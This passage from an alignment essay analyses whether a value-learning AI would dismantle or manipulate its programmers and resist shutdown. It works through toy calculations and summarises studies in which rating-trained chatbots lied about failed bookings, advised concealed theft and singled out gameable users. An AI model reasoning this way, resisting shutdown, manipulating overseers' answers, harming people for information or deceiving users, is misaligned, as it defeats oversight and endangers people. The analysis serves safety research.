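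Dissecting the programmers might be a test of this kind. If the AI's goal is to give them whatever they come to want over the years, the test destroys the people whose wishes it was meant to reveal. If the goal depends only on what they wanted on the day the AI was switched on, the test doesn't change the goal. The meta-utility function determines which goal the AI has.

The agent must also be certain that it will use the information well. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner would do better to skip the experiment. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, finds the same problem in more ordinary machines, because exact updating on evidence is computationally intractable and a sensible agent knows that its updating can go wrong. If the agent gives such a failure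 any probability above zero, there will be some situation in which it maximises expected utility by turning down free information.

In an essay on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a delivery robot that assigns a 60% probability to its user wanting a parcel at home and 40% to his wanting it at the office. If the robot simply pursues whichever goal currently looks most likely, it will take a long detour on its way to the house to avoid meeting the user, because he might send it to the office, and its current goal gives no value to a delivery there. One of Christiano's two remedies is to follow Dewey's formula, so that the robot values information about its goal just as it values information about the traffic. The robot then has a reason to seek out its user, but it also has the motive that worries Yudkowsky.

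Free information can be unwelcome to agents that do not maximise expected utility in the standard way. *Can free evidence be bad* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, which are represented by a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Neth adds that agents that give special weight to the worst case may also avoid evidence because it might mislead them.

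Neth uses these failures against the off-switch game, because an agent that does not value learning about people's preferences has no reason to wait for their decision. The failures also weaken Yudkowsky's argument, but less so, because he describes only what an agent would do by default, whereas a safety guarantee has to hold every time. And designers who built an AI to avoid information would protect themselves from being studied, but the AI wouldn't listen to them either.

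### Listening without obeying

Neth's other objection holds even if every condition of the theorem is met. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the hotel's value to her lies between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely. It is therefore 90% sure she would like the hotel, and booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If her answers are perfectly reliable, it does slightly better by asking her and doing what she says. A hotel she approves is worth 45 on average, so asking yields 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

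Now suppose that her answer misrepresents her wishes 2% of the time, perhaps because the line is noisy or because she is deceiving herself. If she would dislike the hotel, staying there costs her 5 on average. Deferring to her then yields

0.9 × 0.98 × 45 − 0.1 × 0.02 × 5 = 39.68

This is less than Rob gets by booking without asking. The break-even error rate is about 1.2%, and Neth points out that one can construct such a case for any error rate above zero. Hard-wiring Rob to trust her completely would not be a good solution, because an assistant that thought people never sent misleading signals would do badly at many tasks.

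If Alice says no, there is still about a 16% chance that she would like the hotel, and Rob has much more to gain from a good booking than to lose from a bad one. Booking after a refusal is worth about 2.8 on average, so Rob would hear her refusal and book anyway. Deferring would give Rob the same information but take away the option of ignoring her.

An agent can have reason to study a person even when it has reason to ignore her orders. If Alice's answer has a 2% error rate, it is worth nothing to Rob, because Rob books the hotel whatever she says. A perfect reading of her preferences would still be worth 0.5, because it would raise the expected value from 40 to 40.5.

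### From a button press to a brain

A decision to press a button or leave it alone carries at most one bit of information. If the decision is right only 80% of the time, it carries about 0.28 bits about which of two equally likely goals is correct. To pick out one goal from a million equally likely ones, the AI would need about 20 bits, or perfectly reliable answers to 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between its cells. Most of what they store, such as how to ride a bicycle, has little to do with the AI's goal, but a small fraction of it could still give the AI far more information about that goal than a button press.

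An agent could gather that information in steps. It could ask people questions, which is easy but reveals only what they know about themselves and are willing to say. It could watch them make choices that require giving something up, including choices they could not explain. It could scan their brains to look for the preferences behind the behaviour. And if a scanner that is safe for a living person cannot pick up enough detail, the agent could take the brain apart.

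Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give an exact test for whether an agent could gain from such a step in *Agent Incentives*. They draw the decision as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and prove that for a single decision the diagram alone shows which variables the agent could gain from observing. Observing a variable is useless if the agent's other observations block every route by which it could be informative about the agent's utility. In one example, a program that predicts university grades can gain from knowing a student's high school but not the student's gender, because gender is unconnected to grades in that example.

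For an AI and its programmers, the diagram would be a chain from the programmers' wishes, through their brains, to their orders. An AI that has heard only an order can still learn more about their wishes by studying their brains, but once it has fully read their brains, the order adds nothing, because everything it could reveal about their wishes has to pass through their brains. The one exception is an order that contains news about the world. If a programmer shouts "stop" because she has just seen smoke coming from the server room, the AI could not have learned about the smoke from an earlier scan of her brain.

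### When dismantling wins

In an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, Yudkowsky wrote that it is better for the AI to "extract all the tangled info from the humans" and then act on it. He added that the AI stops looking when more information is worth less than what it would give up to get it. Whether it goes as far as dismantling anyone therefore depends on how much it would gain from the information and how much it would give up.

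The figures in this example are invented. The AI again has two equally likely goals. The right one is worth 100 and the wrong one 0. Asking the programmers lets it pick the right goal 80% of the time and takes negligible time and effort. A harmless scan raises this to 95% but uses time and effort worth 10. Dismantling the programmers raises it to 99% and uses time and effort worth only 2, because the AI no longer has to keep anyone alive and unhurt. L is the average loss that the candidate utility functions assign to the programmers' deaths.

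| Policy | Chance of the right goal | Cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down and leave it to people | – | 0 | 60 |
| Ask, then act | 80% | 0 | 80 |
| Scan harmlessly, then act | 95% | 10 | 85 |
| Dismantle, then act | 99% | 2 | 97 − L |

Even without a brain scanner, the AI would prefer the sixth policy to shutting down if it expected a conversation with the programmers to lead it to the right goal more than 60% of the time.

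Dismantling also has to score higher than the harmless scan, which it does only if L is below 12. Lower effort accounts for 8 of those 12 points and better accuracy for 4, so the AI would be killing its programmers mainly to save effort and only partly to learn more. The accuracy gain is small because the scan already provides most of the benefit of information. The AI scores 55 with no information, 95 with the scan before subtracting the effort it takes, and 100 with perfect information.

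The small downside of dismantling also depends on nobody being able to stop the AI. Suppose an attempt might fail, and people would then shut the AI down and reach their usual 60. Even if L is zero, the AI prefers the harmless scan once the chance of failure exceeds about 32%. A weak AI's chance of failure would usually be higher than that, and Yudkowsky makes his claim only about a sufficiently advanced agent.

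If more depends on the AI's choice, a small gain in accuracy is worth more. Suppose that the right goal is worth 1,000, because the AI now manages a continent and not just a valley, and the costs stay the same. The scan yields 950 − 10 = 940 and dismantling yields 990 − 2 − L = 988 − L, so dismantling wins if L is below 48. In general it wins if

L < 8 + 0.04 × (value of the right goal)

The result then depends on whether L grows too.

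| Value of the right goal | Dismantling wins if L is below | L if the deaths always cost 20 | L if the deaths cost 10% of that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 20 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 20 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 408 | 20 | 1,000 |

If the deaths always subtract 20 from the value of the outcome, the programmers are safe when little is at stake and in danger when a lot is. If the deaths subtract 10% of whatever the right goal is worth, the reverse is true. The threshold is 4%, the gap in accuracy between the two methods. A larger proportional loss protects the programmers whenever the stakes are high enough, and a smaller one never does.

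### Whether the AI would know that people do not want to die

Christiano, among others, objects that an AI with any realistic uncertainty about human wishes would not do this. Even if it were unsure about much else, it would know that people do not want to be killed, because that is one of the most obvious facts about them. In the calculation, he expects L to be large.

The AI wouldn't have to be sure of this. Suppose it gives a probability of 90% to candidates under which the programmers' deaths don't matter, and 10% to candidates under which they are a loss of 200. Then L is 0.1 × 200 = 20, which is enough to rule out dismantling when the right goal is worth 100. So a modest suspicion that killing people is very bad protects the programmers, and an AI that has learned anything about people should be much surer that it is bad.

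If L is uncertain, the AI can also ask. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Russell replied that an AI that can still learn about its goal will act cautiously, ask permission and observe more. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the deaths cost 200 and a 95% chance that they cost nothing, so that L is 10. Without asking, the AI would dismantle the programmers and expect 87. If it asks first and can trust the answer, it dismantles them only if they don't mind and otherwise uses the scan, for an expected

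0.95 × 97 + 0.05 × 85 = 96.4

The question is worth 9.4, so by the same reasoning as in the off-switch game, the AI should ask it. But that reasoning holds only if the AI thinks the answer could go either way. Real programmers would refuse under almost any circumstances. If the AI expects a refusal whichever candidate is true, a refusal gives it no evidence about L, and asking would only warn the programmers.

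Christiano's objection is weaker when the stakes are high. An AI that is certain the deaths do 200 units of harm will still dismantle the programmers if the right goal is worth 10,000, because the threshold is then 408. This AI knows that people do not want to die, but it has concluded that a few deaths are worth a better chance of getting everything else right. A candidate utility function that adds up benefits and harms impartially would assign such a trade a positive value if the future of billions of people depended on the AI's choice.

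Most people would be appalled by that trade, and an AI that understood them well would know this. Its candidate goals would then treat killing the programmers as almost forbidden, or at least as a loss that grows with the stakes. This seems to me reason enough to doubt that such an AI would take its programmers apart.

But the programmers would be safe because the candidates were accurate, not because the AI respected correction. The AI would spare them for the same reason it would spare a passer-by. If every candidate concerns the colour of paperclips, as in Astral Codex Ten's comic version, L is zero however unsure the AI is about the colour. That AI doesn't need a scanner. It asks people their favourite colour, hears that it is red, and kills them. Christiano accepts this side of the argument and considers it a good reason to think that designers will still have to get the goal right even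 if the AI is uncertain about utility.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* writes that if designers could solve the other problems with this approach, the resulting AI would prevent people from shutting it down, but that this would be fine because the AI would be "aligned but not corrigible". This is a reasonable position for anyone confident that the AI's candidate goals are right, but people who want a shutdown button usually want it in case those goals are wrong.

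### What living programmers are worth

The AI might also keep its programmers alive because living people go on producing evidence. Suppose the AI could watch them for another year after a harmless scan, at no extra cost, and that this would raise its accuracy from 95% to 98%. The harmless course would then be worth 88, and dismantling them would be worth more only if L were below 9. If the right goal were worth 1,000, the threshold would fall from 48 to 18.

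This protection may not last because, as the LessWrong post suggests, the amount an agent expects to learn about its utility function soon falls towards zero. An agent with two equally likely goals can learn at most one bit in total about which is right, and an agent with ten can learn about 3.3 bits. After a scan that is 95% accurate, the agent with two goals has less than 0.3 bits left to learn, however long its programmers live. A detailed enough record of their brains might also let it predict what they would have said later, in which case it would lose little by their absence.

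This limit assumes that the goal stays the same. If the meta-utility function ties the goal to what the programmers want as their wishes change, they remain a source of new evidence for as long as they live, and dismantling them would destroy that source. Such an AI has a strong reason to keep them alive, though it may also have a reason to steer their wishes towards something easy to satisfy.

Better harmless methods would protect the programmers more reliably. If the scan were also 99% accurate but still lowered the payoff by 10, the AI would choose dismantling only if L were below 8, and higher stakes would no longer raise that threshold. If the scan lowered the payoff by only 2, as dismantling does, any loss from the deaths would be enough to make the AI choose the scan. An AI that could work out a person's values from a dismantled brain would presumably also be very good at interviews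 and at learning from people's writing and actions. So it is far from obvious that the most capable agents would have the most to gain from dissection. Yudkowsky's image of programmers in pieces requires a destructive method that stays clearly better or easier than every harmless one.

His broader claim holds even if studying the programmers does them no harm. A harmless scan that was 99% accurate and reduced utility by 2 would be worth 97, while shutting down would still be worth 60. As gentle methods improve, the AI has less reason to hurt its programmers but also less reason to obey them.

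Russell asked Yudkowsky what would be wrong with the AI only continuing to observe, if this was certain to be harmless. If it was not certain, Russell argued, the AI would have a reason to let people decide. But the AI in the sixth policy keeps observing after people have tried to shut it down, and then acts on its own conclusions. People may hate that even if nobody gets hurt. Let R be the amount the candidate utility functions subtract when the AI overrules people this way. With the original figures, the harmless scan yields 85 − R, so the AI obeys the shutdown order if R is above 25. If the right goal is worth 1,000 and people could still achieve 60% of that, the AI obeys only if R is above 340.

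No finite R is large enough for every case. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) propose giving the shutdown instruction lexical priority, which in effect makes R infinite, so that no gain on the AI's other tasks can make up for evading a shutdown. Giving the programmers' lives the same priority would make L infinite and rule out dismantling them however high the stakes, but it would leave the AI free to scan them and carry on. In both cases the protection comes from a ranking the designers impose rather than from the AI's uncertainty about its goal.

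## Why the agent may try to change what the programmers say

A meta-utility function can tie an AI's goal to its programmers in two ways that sound alike. For the AI that manages a valley and has to choose between timber and wildlife, the designers could write that timber is the right goal if the programmers preferred timber on the day they switched the AI on. Or they could write that timber is the right goal if the programmers answer "timber" when the AI asks. Under the first rule, the AI gains nothing by bribing a programmer to say "timber", because the bribe can't change what she preferred on that day and only spoils the evidence about it. Under the second rule, the bribe makes timber the right goal, so the AI has a reason to offer it if timber is easier to achieve than wildlife.

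### The child who asks a parent

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a child who asks only one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so a child with the banker's goal scores 10 and a child with the doctor's goal scores 1. Whether the child learns anything by asking depends on what it expects each parent to say.

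| What the child believes | Value of asking the mother | Value of asking the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

A learning process is uninfluenceable if it only uncovers facts that the agent cannot change. There must be a fixed rule that gives the probability of each candidate utility function U*i* in each possible world *w*, and after any history *h* the agent's probabilities must follow from what *h* reveals about the world:

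P(U*i* | *h*) = Σ*w* P(U*i* | *w*) × P(*w* | *h*)

A process is unriggable if the agent cannot shift the result on average. For every plan of action π, the following sum must come out the same, and the same must hold from any later point in the history:

Σ*h* P(*h* | π) × [ Σ*i* P(U*i* | *h*) × U*i* ]

If the sum depends on the plan, the process is riggable. In the last row of the table, the child already knows how each parent will answer, so it can choose its own career by choosing which parent to ask.

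Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the middle row shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Asking either parent gives the child an even chance of each career, so the child cannot change the odds by choosing whom to ask. But in the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain of banking if it asks the mother and certain of medicine if it asks the father. If the right career were a fact about that world, it would not depend on whom the child asked. Here the choice of parent determines the answer, even though the child cannot predict which answer it will get.

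An agent with a riggable process may choose an action that leaves it worse off under every one of its candidate goals. If asking the mother means losing 1 point whichever career is right, the child in the last row still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that agents with unriggable processes never make this kind of sacrifice.

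### Cake or death

Armstrong's 2015 paper had already illustrated the problem with a grimmer choice, taken from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people, and it can either bake one cake or kill three people. If it doesn't ask, it kills three people, because that has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, while baking one cake has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it can ask and has no idea what the answer will be, asking has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

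If the agent predicts that the answer will be "cake", asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5. The agent therefore doesn't ask, and kills three people. If cakes were the easier option, it would be so keen to ask that it would give up some utility for the answer.

The flaw is that the agent can predict the answer without already believing it. Armstrong proposes a condition called conservation of expected ethics. The agent's current probability for each candidate goal must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later, whatever it does. A consistent reasoner's beliefs about ordinary facts already work this way. For example, a man who is certain that tomorrow's test will show he is ill should believe today that he is ill. An agent that meets the condition and expects to hear "cake" already values cake, so it has no reason to avoid the question.

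Armstrong then shows that this is not enough. Suppose the agent can achieve three units of the easier goal or one unit of the harder goal, and will find out which is easier before it acts. A reliable source is about to tell it that the harder goal is the right one. If the agent avoids the source, it pursues the easier goal, with an expected value of 1.5 because that goal has a 50% chance of being right. If it listens, it pursues the harder goal, with a value of 1. It therefore has a reason to avoid the source, even though its average probability for each goal is 50% either way. Armstrong's stronger condition requires the averages to match given any fact, such as which goal is easier. He did not know how to build an agent that satisfies this condition, or whether the condition is too strict to be useful.

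Armstrong and colleagues' chess example has the same structure. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can press a switch that reverses its goal but not the side it plays. The process is unriggable because, with or without the switch, the agent is equally likely to end up wanting white or black to win. But if it presses the switch, it always wants its opponent to win. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent presses the switch and throws every game, although its designers wanted it to play to win.

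A theorem in the same paper connects the two properties. For any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of possible worlds, that leads to exactly the same optimal behaviour. This sounds reassuring, but the matching process may contain goals that nobody had in mind. For the child in the middle row of the table, it contains these:

- If both parents would say "banker", the goal is 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor.
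- If both would say "doctor", the goal is 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker.
- If they would disagree, the goal is half of each.

A child who hears "banker" from its mother does not know whether its father would agree. The average of the first goal and the last is the banker's goal, so the child behaves as if it had discovered that banking was right. The theorem changes how the agent is described but not how it behaves, so the chess agent still loses on purpose.

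### The envelope

Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by tying the goal to something that the agent's actions cannot affect. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. An AI told to pursue the goal that people wrote in the envelope an hour ago can only find out what they wrote, but an AI told to pursue the goal that the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own. A third option is to tell the AI to pursue the goal that people would have put in the envelope in an hour if they had never turned it on. The AI can still slip in a note, but the note is not evidence of what people would have written if the AI had stayed off.

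They tested this remedy on a small grid. An agent starts one square from the father and two squares from the mother. Money, worth 10 to a banker, lies on one side, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, lies on the other. The agent loses 0.1 for each step. The standard agent values the two careers equally until it reaches a parent, then adopts the career that parent names. The counterfactual agent pursues the career that the mother would name if it walked straight to her, and the experimenters took her answer as correct.

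| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the mother's answer | Score of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
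| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but walks over to hear it anyway, because only her spoken answer can give it the goal it wants. The second row is worse because the agent knows that both parents want it to become a doctor, and avoids them so that it can keep counting the money at half its value. An AI like this would stay away from its programmers exactly when it expected them to correct it.

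### When an agent would control its programmers

Causal diagrams can show what an agent could gain from controlling a variable, as well as from observing it. Everitt and colleagues call a reason to control a variable an instrumental control incentive. For a single decision, an agent can have this incentive only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision, through the variable, to its utility. If there is such a chain, the agent has the incentive for at least one set of numbers that fits the diagram.

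One example is a program that recommends posts and scores a point for each click. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the program may have a reason to change the opinions. For instance, it might stir up strong emotions if emotional people's clicks are easier to predict. The opinions the user held beforehand also affect the clicks. The program can gain by learning about those opinions, but its choice of posts comes too late to change them.

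Everitt and colleagues score the program on the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original tastes, so changing her opinions doesn't raise its score. This works only if the model predicts what the original user would have clicked, not what she clicks after weeks of inflammatory posts.

The same test applies to programmers, and the result depends on what the meta-utility function refers to.

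| What fixes the goal | Chain from the AI's decision to its utility | What the AI has reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| What the programmers wanted on the first day | None through those wishes | Find out what they wanted |
| What they say when asked | Decision → answer → utility | Obtain the answer that is easiest to satisfy |
| What they come to want | Decision → later wishes → utility | Shape their wishes |

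A diagram can show that the AI may have a reason to change what its programmers say, but not how strong that reason is. Honest persuasion might be enough to get the desired answer, or the AI might judge that no method is worth using.

The last row is the hardest to fix, because people's wishes change and most people would want an AI to keep up with them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways to define what an AI should aim for when it can affect what people want. Each one either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or makes the AI too risk-averse to be practical.

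An agent's concern for people's welfare protects them less well from influence than from being killed. *The Veto Variable* makes this point about an agent that regards its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. If its goal is to maximise everyone's total welfare, it has no reason to destroy humanity, but it may have a reason to manipulate the few people who can overrule it. Suppose ten people hold the veto in a population of a billion, all equally well off. Even if manipulation reduced the ten people's welfare to zero, total welfare would fall by only one part in a hundred million.

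### What an uninfluenceable agent still wants

An uninfluenceable process removes the agent's reason to choose its programmers' answers, but the agent still has a reason to extract them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines agents that treat the user's true preferences as a fixed unknown, as the robot in an assistance game does. Such an agent can only want the user's data to be more informative about the goal, provided that the data affects the world only through the agent's own choices, carries no other useful information, and does not directly count towards the agent's utility. The paper describes this desire for information as often desirable, but warns that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to get it.

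In the valley, an AI that wants to know what its programmers preferred on the first day has no reason to use bribes or leading questions, because they make answers less informative. It could instead use a truth drug, a threat to punish lies, or a brain scan. As with dismantling, it would refrain only if these methods took too many resources.

The standard remedy for manipulation therefore leads back to Yudkowsky's original argument. An agent that can choose its programmers' answers has less need to take their brains apart, though it may study them to learn how to persuade them. If designers replace the second rule in the valley with the first, the agent can no longer choose the answers and has to discover them, so it loses its motive to manipulate the programmers but gains a motive to take their brains apart.

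The counterfactual version may also make a shutdown button unreliable. According to the 2019 paper, an agent of this kind may ignore a real change to its goal if people would not have made that change in the imagined case. Orders to stop are usually changes of this kind, because programmers give them after seeing the AI do something alarming, and if they had never turned it on, they would have had nothing to stop. The AI could study the programmers to work out what they would have written in the envelope and still treat their actual order as irrelevant.

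Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that a learning process which people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". To avoid this, designers must settle many things in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

### Chatbots that learn from their users' ratings

A company that trains a chatbot to earn a thumbs-up from its users has built a process of the second kind, because the score depends on what people say and the chatbot can affect what they say. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of training with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training. In most of the experiments, a second copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.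 In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the best-rated sixteenth of its conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth. The conversations came from about 128,000 opening prompts covering therapy, bookings, advice on risky choices, and politics.

Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot praised the plan and advised her on how to avoid being noticed. The chatbot learned to respond to failures of the booking tool by saying that the booking had gone through, or by talking the user out of the trip.

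Most real users would presumably not reward such replies, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to single them out and behaved properly with everyone else. It could use almost any clue to identify them. In one version, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use it. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart as they talked. In that version, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

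Two remedies did less than the researchers hoped. Adding ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

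These experiments are weaker evidence about rigging than they may seem. The researchers built simulated users who reward bad advice, so the results show that training can find such a weakness, not how common it is. Williams and colleagues also classify their results as "feedback gaming", which exploits flaws in how people already rate replies, rather than tampering, which changes people's values more deeply. The chatbot does not have to plan any of this, since training reinforces whatever earned high ratings.

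In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) followed up with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and made half of the users gameable. They measured how much more harmful each model became towards gameable users than towards the rest. In therapy conversations, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. In the other two settings, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of +0.81 for advice on risky choices and +0.72 for politics.

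To explain the reversal, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy. Telling the models they were therapists was enough to remove the link between size and harm. The researchers then also stated which users were vulnerable and removed the differences in writing style that had revealed which users were gameable. With these changes, the larger models became the safer ones, roughly as in therapy. Larger models seem to be better both at heeding an explicit warning and at noticing and exploiting a user's unstated wish for approval.

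Safety training gave some protection. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful in therapy conversations as the smallest models with it. But a model's behaviour before training on ratings did not reliably predict its behaviour afterwards. Three of the models showed no difference in harm between the two groups of users at the start, and one of these ended up worse than much smaller models. All of these models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and their users were simulated too.

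*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that users had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025, looking for cases in which the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Most often the chatbot had agreed too readily with the user's existing beliefs, for example that relatives and government agencies were conspiring against them. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with potential for distortion more often than to the average conversation. A company that trained a chatbot on those ratings would be rewarding it for such conversations, though this does not show that training on ratings caused them.

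## Why it may resist shutdown before it has learned anything

The fourth premise of Yudkowsky's argument concerns an AI that no longer wants anything from its programmers, unlike one that studies them or steers their answers. Such an AI is fully updated, meaning it has all the evidence it considers worth gathering and little reason left to defer to anyone. Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Arbital also concludes that an agent that can foresee this state has a reason to refuse shutdown now, while it still knows almost nothing about its goal.

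### How orders lose their force

The AI in the earlier examples has two possible goals. It scores 100 for pursuing the right one, 0 for the wrong one and 55 for a compromise, and if it shuts down, people score 60. If it has finished learning and favours one goal when its programmers order it to shut down, it does better by carrying on as long as it remains more than 60% confident that this goal is right. The order can lower its confidence to 60% only if programmers are much more likely to give such an order when the AI is wrong than when it is right.

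| The AI's confidence before the order | How many times likelier the order must be if the AI is wrong |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2.7 |
| 95% | 13 |
| 99% | 66 |
| 99.9% | 666 |

If a nervous programmer orders a shutdown in one out of twenty cases where nothing is wrong, her order can be at most 20 times likelier when the AI has the wrong goal than when it has the right one. An AI that is 99% confident in its goal therefore ignores her. An order can also be too convincing. If it is 200 times likelier when the AI is wrong, the same AI's confidence falls to 33%, and it switches to the other goal and carries on. If the AI has studied the programmers closely enough to predict the order, the AI learns nothing about its goal from receiving it.

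*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes a human parallel in which someone seeks the approval of an imagined overseer only when he thinks the overseer knows more than he does. As he learns, he consults the overseer less, and eventually not at all.

A fully updated agent may still be uncertain about its goal. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the off-switch paper, pointed out that people spend time and mental effort working out what they want. The best arrangement between a person and a robot may therefore leave the robot with an incomplete picture of her utility function. An AI could stop asking at 80% confidence because further answers would take people more time and effort than they were worth. It would still heed a fairly informative order, but otherwise it would act on its own.

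Filan suggested to Hadfield-Menell that a robot must eventually learn all it can from human behaviour. Hadfield-Menell replied that this need not happen if people's preferences drift. He added that if the designers had set up the learning correctly and the robot's uncertainty was gone, nobody would need an off switch. Drift gives an AI a reason to keep listening to people, but only a weak reason to shut down, because it cannot act on their later preferences once it is off.

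A very surprising shutdown order is a harder case. If the AI put the chance that its programmers would try to stop it at one in a billion, and they then try, it should suspect that it has misunderstood them. This means it was not fully updated and has more to learn. But its natural next step is to investigate, which it can do only while it is running.

### Why the resistance starts early

Suppose the order comes on the first day, when the AI thinks its two goals are equally likely. If it had to act on what it already knows, it would shut down, because shutting down scores 60 and staying on scores 55. But it expects that a harmless scan of its programmers would let it pick the right goal 95% of the time, for a score of 85 after subtracting the effort. It doesn't know which goal the scan will favour, but staying on is worth more than shutting down either way. In the exchange that Astral Codex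 Ten published, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI can foresee the end of its learning and "will act to defend itself now".

The AI doesn't even have to be confident that it will get the chance to learn. Let *f* be the probability that it does, and suppose that otherwise it falls back on the compromise. It prefers to stay on if

85*f* + 55 × (1 − *f*) > 60

which holds whenever *f* is above one in six. A wider range of candidates raises the bar. With ten equally likely goals and no useful compromise, the AI's fallback is a guess worth 10, and *f* must exceed two thirds.

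A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley shows how such a preference leads to resistance. Thorstad (2026) sets out and examines its assumptions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make people less likely to press it, or make them more likely to press it. Thornley proves that if the agent prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, it will reliably try to prevent a press. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the AI does nothing, 10% if it interferes and 90% if it encourages people. With the figures above, doing nothing is worth 72.5, interfering 82.5 and encouraging people 62.5, so the AI interferes.

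One of Thornley's six assumptions is backward induction, which means the agent predicts what it would choose at the next step and uses that prediction to value its options now. The score of 85 can therefore affect what the AI does about the button today, even though the score depends on a scan the AI has not yet made.

### What the agent has to be able to do

The argument makes two assumptions about the agent: that it foresees its own later conclusion, and that it reasons as a consistent Bayesian. For such a reasoner, the present probability of any claim X must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to hold after seeing the evidence *e*:

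P(X) = Σ*e* P(*e*) × P(X | *e*)

Let X be the claim that the world will go better, by the AI's true utility function, if the AI runs things without human interference. If every result the AI might see would leave it at least 99% sure of X, it must already be at least 99% sure. It can't consistently have an open mind now if it expects to conclude later that it should not have let its programmers stop it.

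Arbital argues that if people can predict where the AI's learning will lead, an AI that predicts at least as well as people can too. Such an AI behaves as if the learning had already happened. The page adds that reasoning about this one question as well as a very able person seems to be enough, and less might do, so the AI need not outdo people at everything. The calculation with *f* supports this, since the AI only has to notice that it has a fair chance of learning more and then acting on it.

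An agent that lacks foresight compares only what it can achieve with its present knowledge, and accepts shutdown. Wängberg and colleagues list a related existing proposal, an agent that doesn't resist shutdown because it is designed so that it cannot learn that shutdown is possible. Its designers would have to hide that possibility from an AI whose main task is to find out what people think. The argument also assumes that the AI values what it will learn later, which may not be true. Christiano's delivery robot gave no weight to later learning, which might have made it easier to switch off.

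### The goal at the end of the learning

Arbital uses the letter T for the goal that the meta-utility function settles on after the AI has seen all the evidence it can reasonably obtain. If E is that evidence, then

T = Σ*i* P(U*i* | E) × U*i*

The AI cannot resolve any doubt that remains at this point, so it averages over it, as the averaging agent did. If the evidence leaves the AI 95% sure of wildlife and 5% sure of timber, T is 0.95 × wildlife + 0.05 × timber. The AI pursues this single utility function as a fixed-goal agent would. Arbital concludes that an AI that can foresee this result will be exactly as corrigible or incorrigible as one whose designers gave it T at the start.

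There seems to be a gap here, because an AI that hasn't yet learned whether its programmers prefer timber or wildlife does not know what T is. Dewey's formula for a value learner closes it. The formula multiplies the probability of each possible history *h* by this sum:

G(*h*) = Σ*i* P(U*i* | *h*) × U*i*(*h*)

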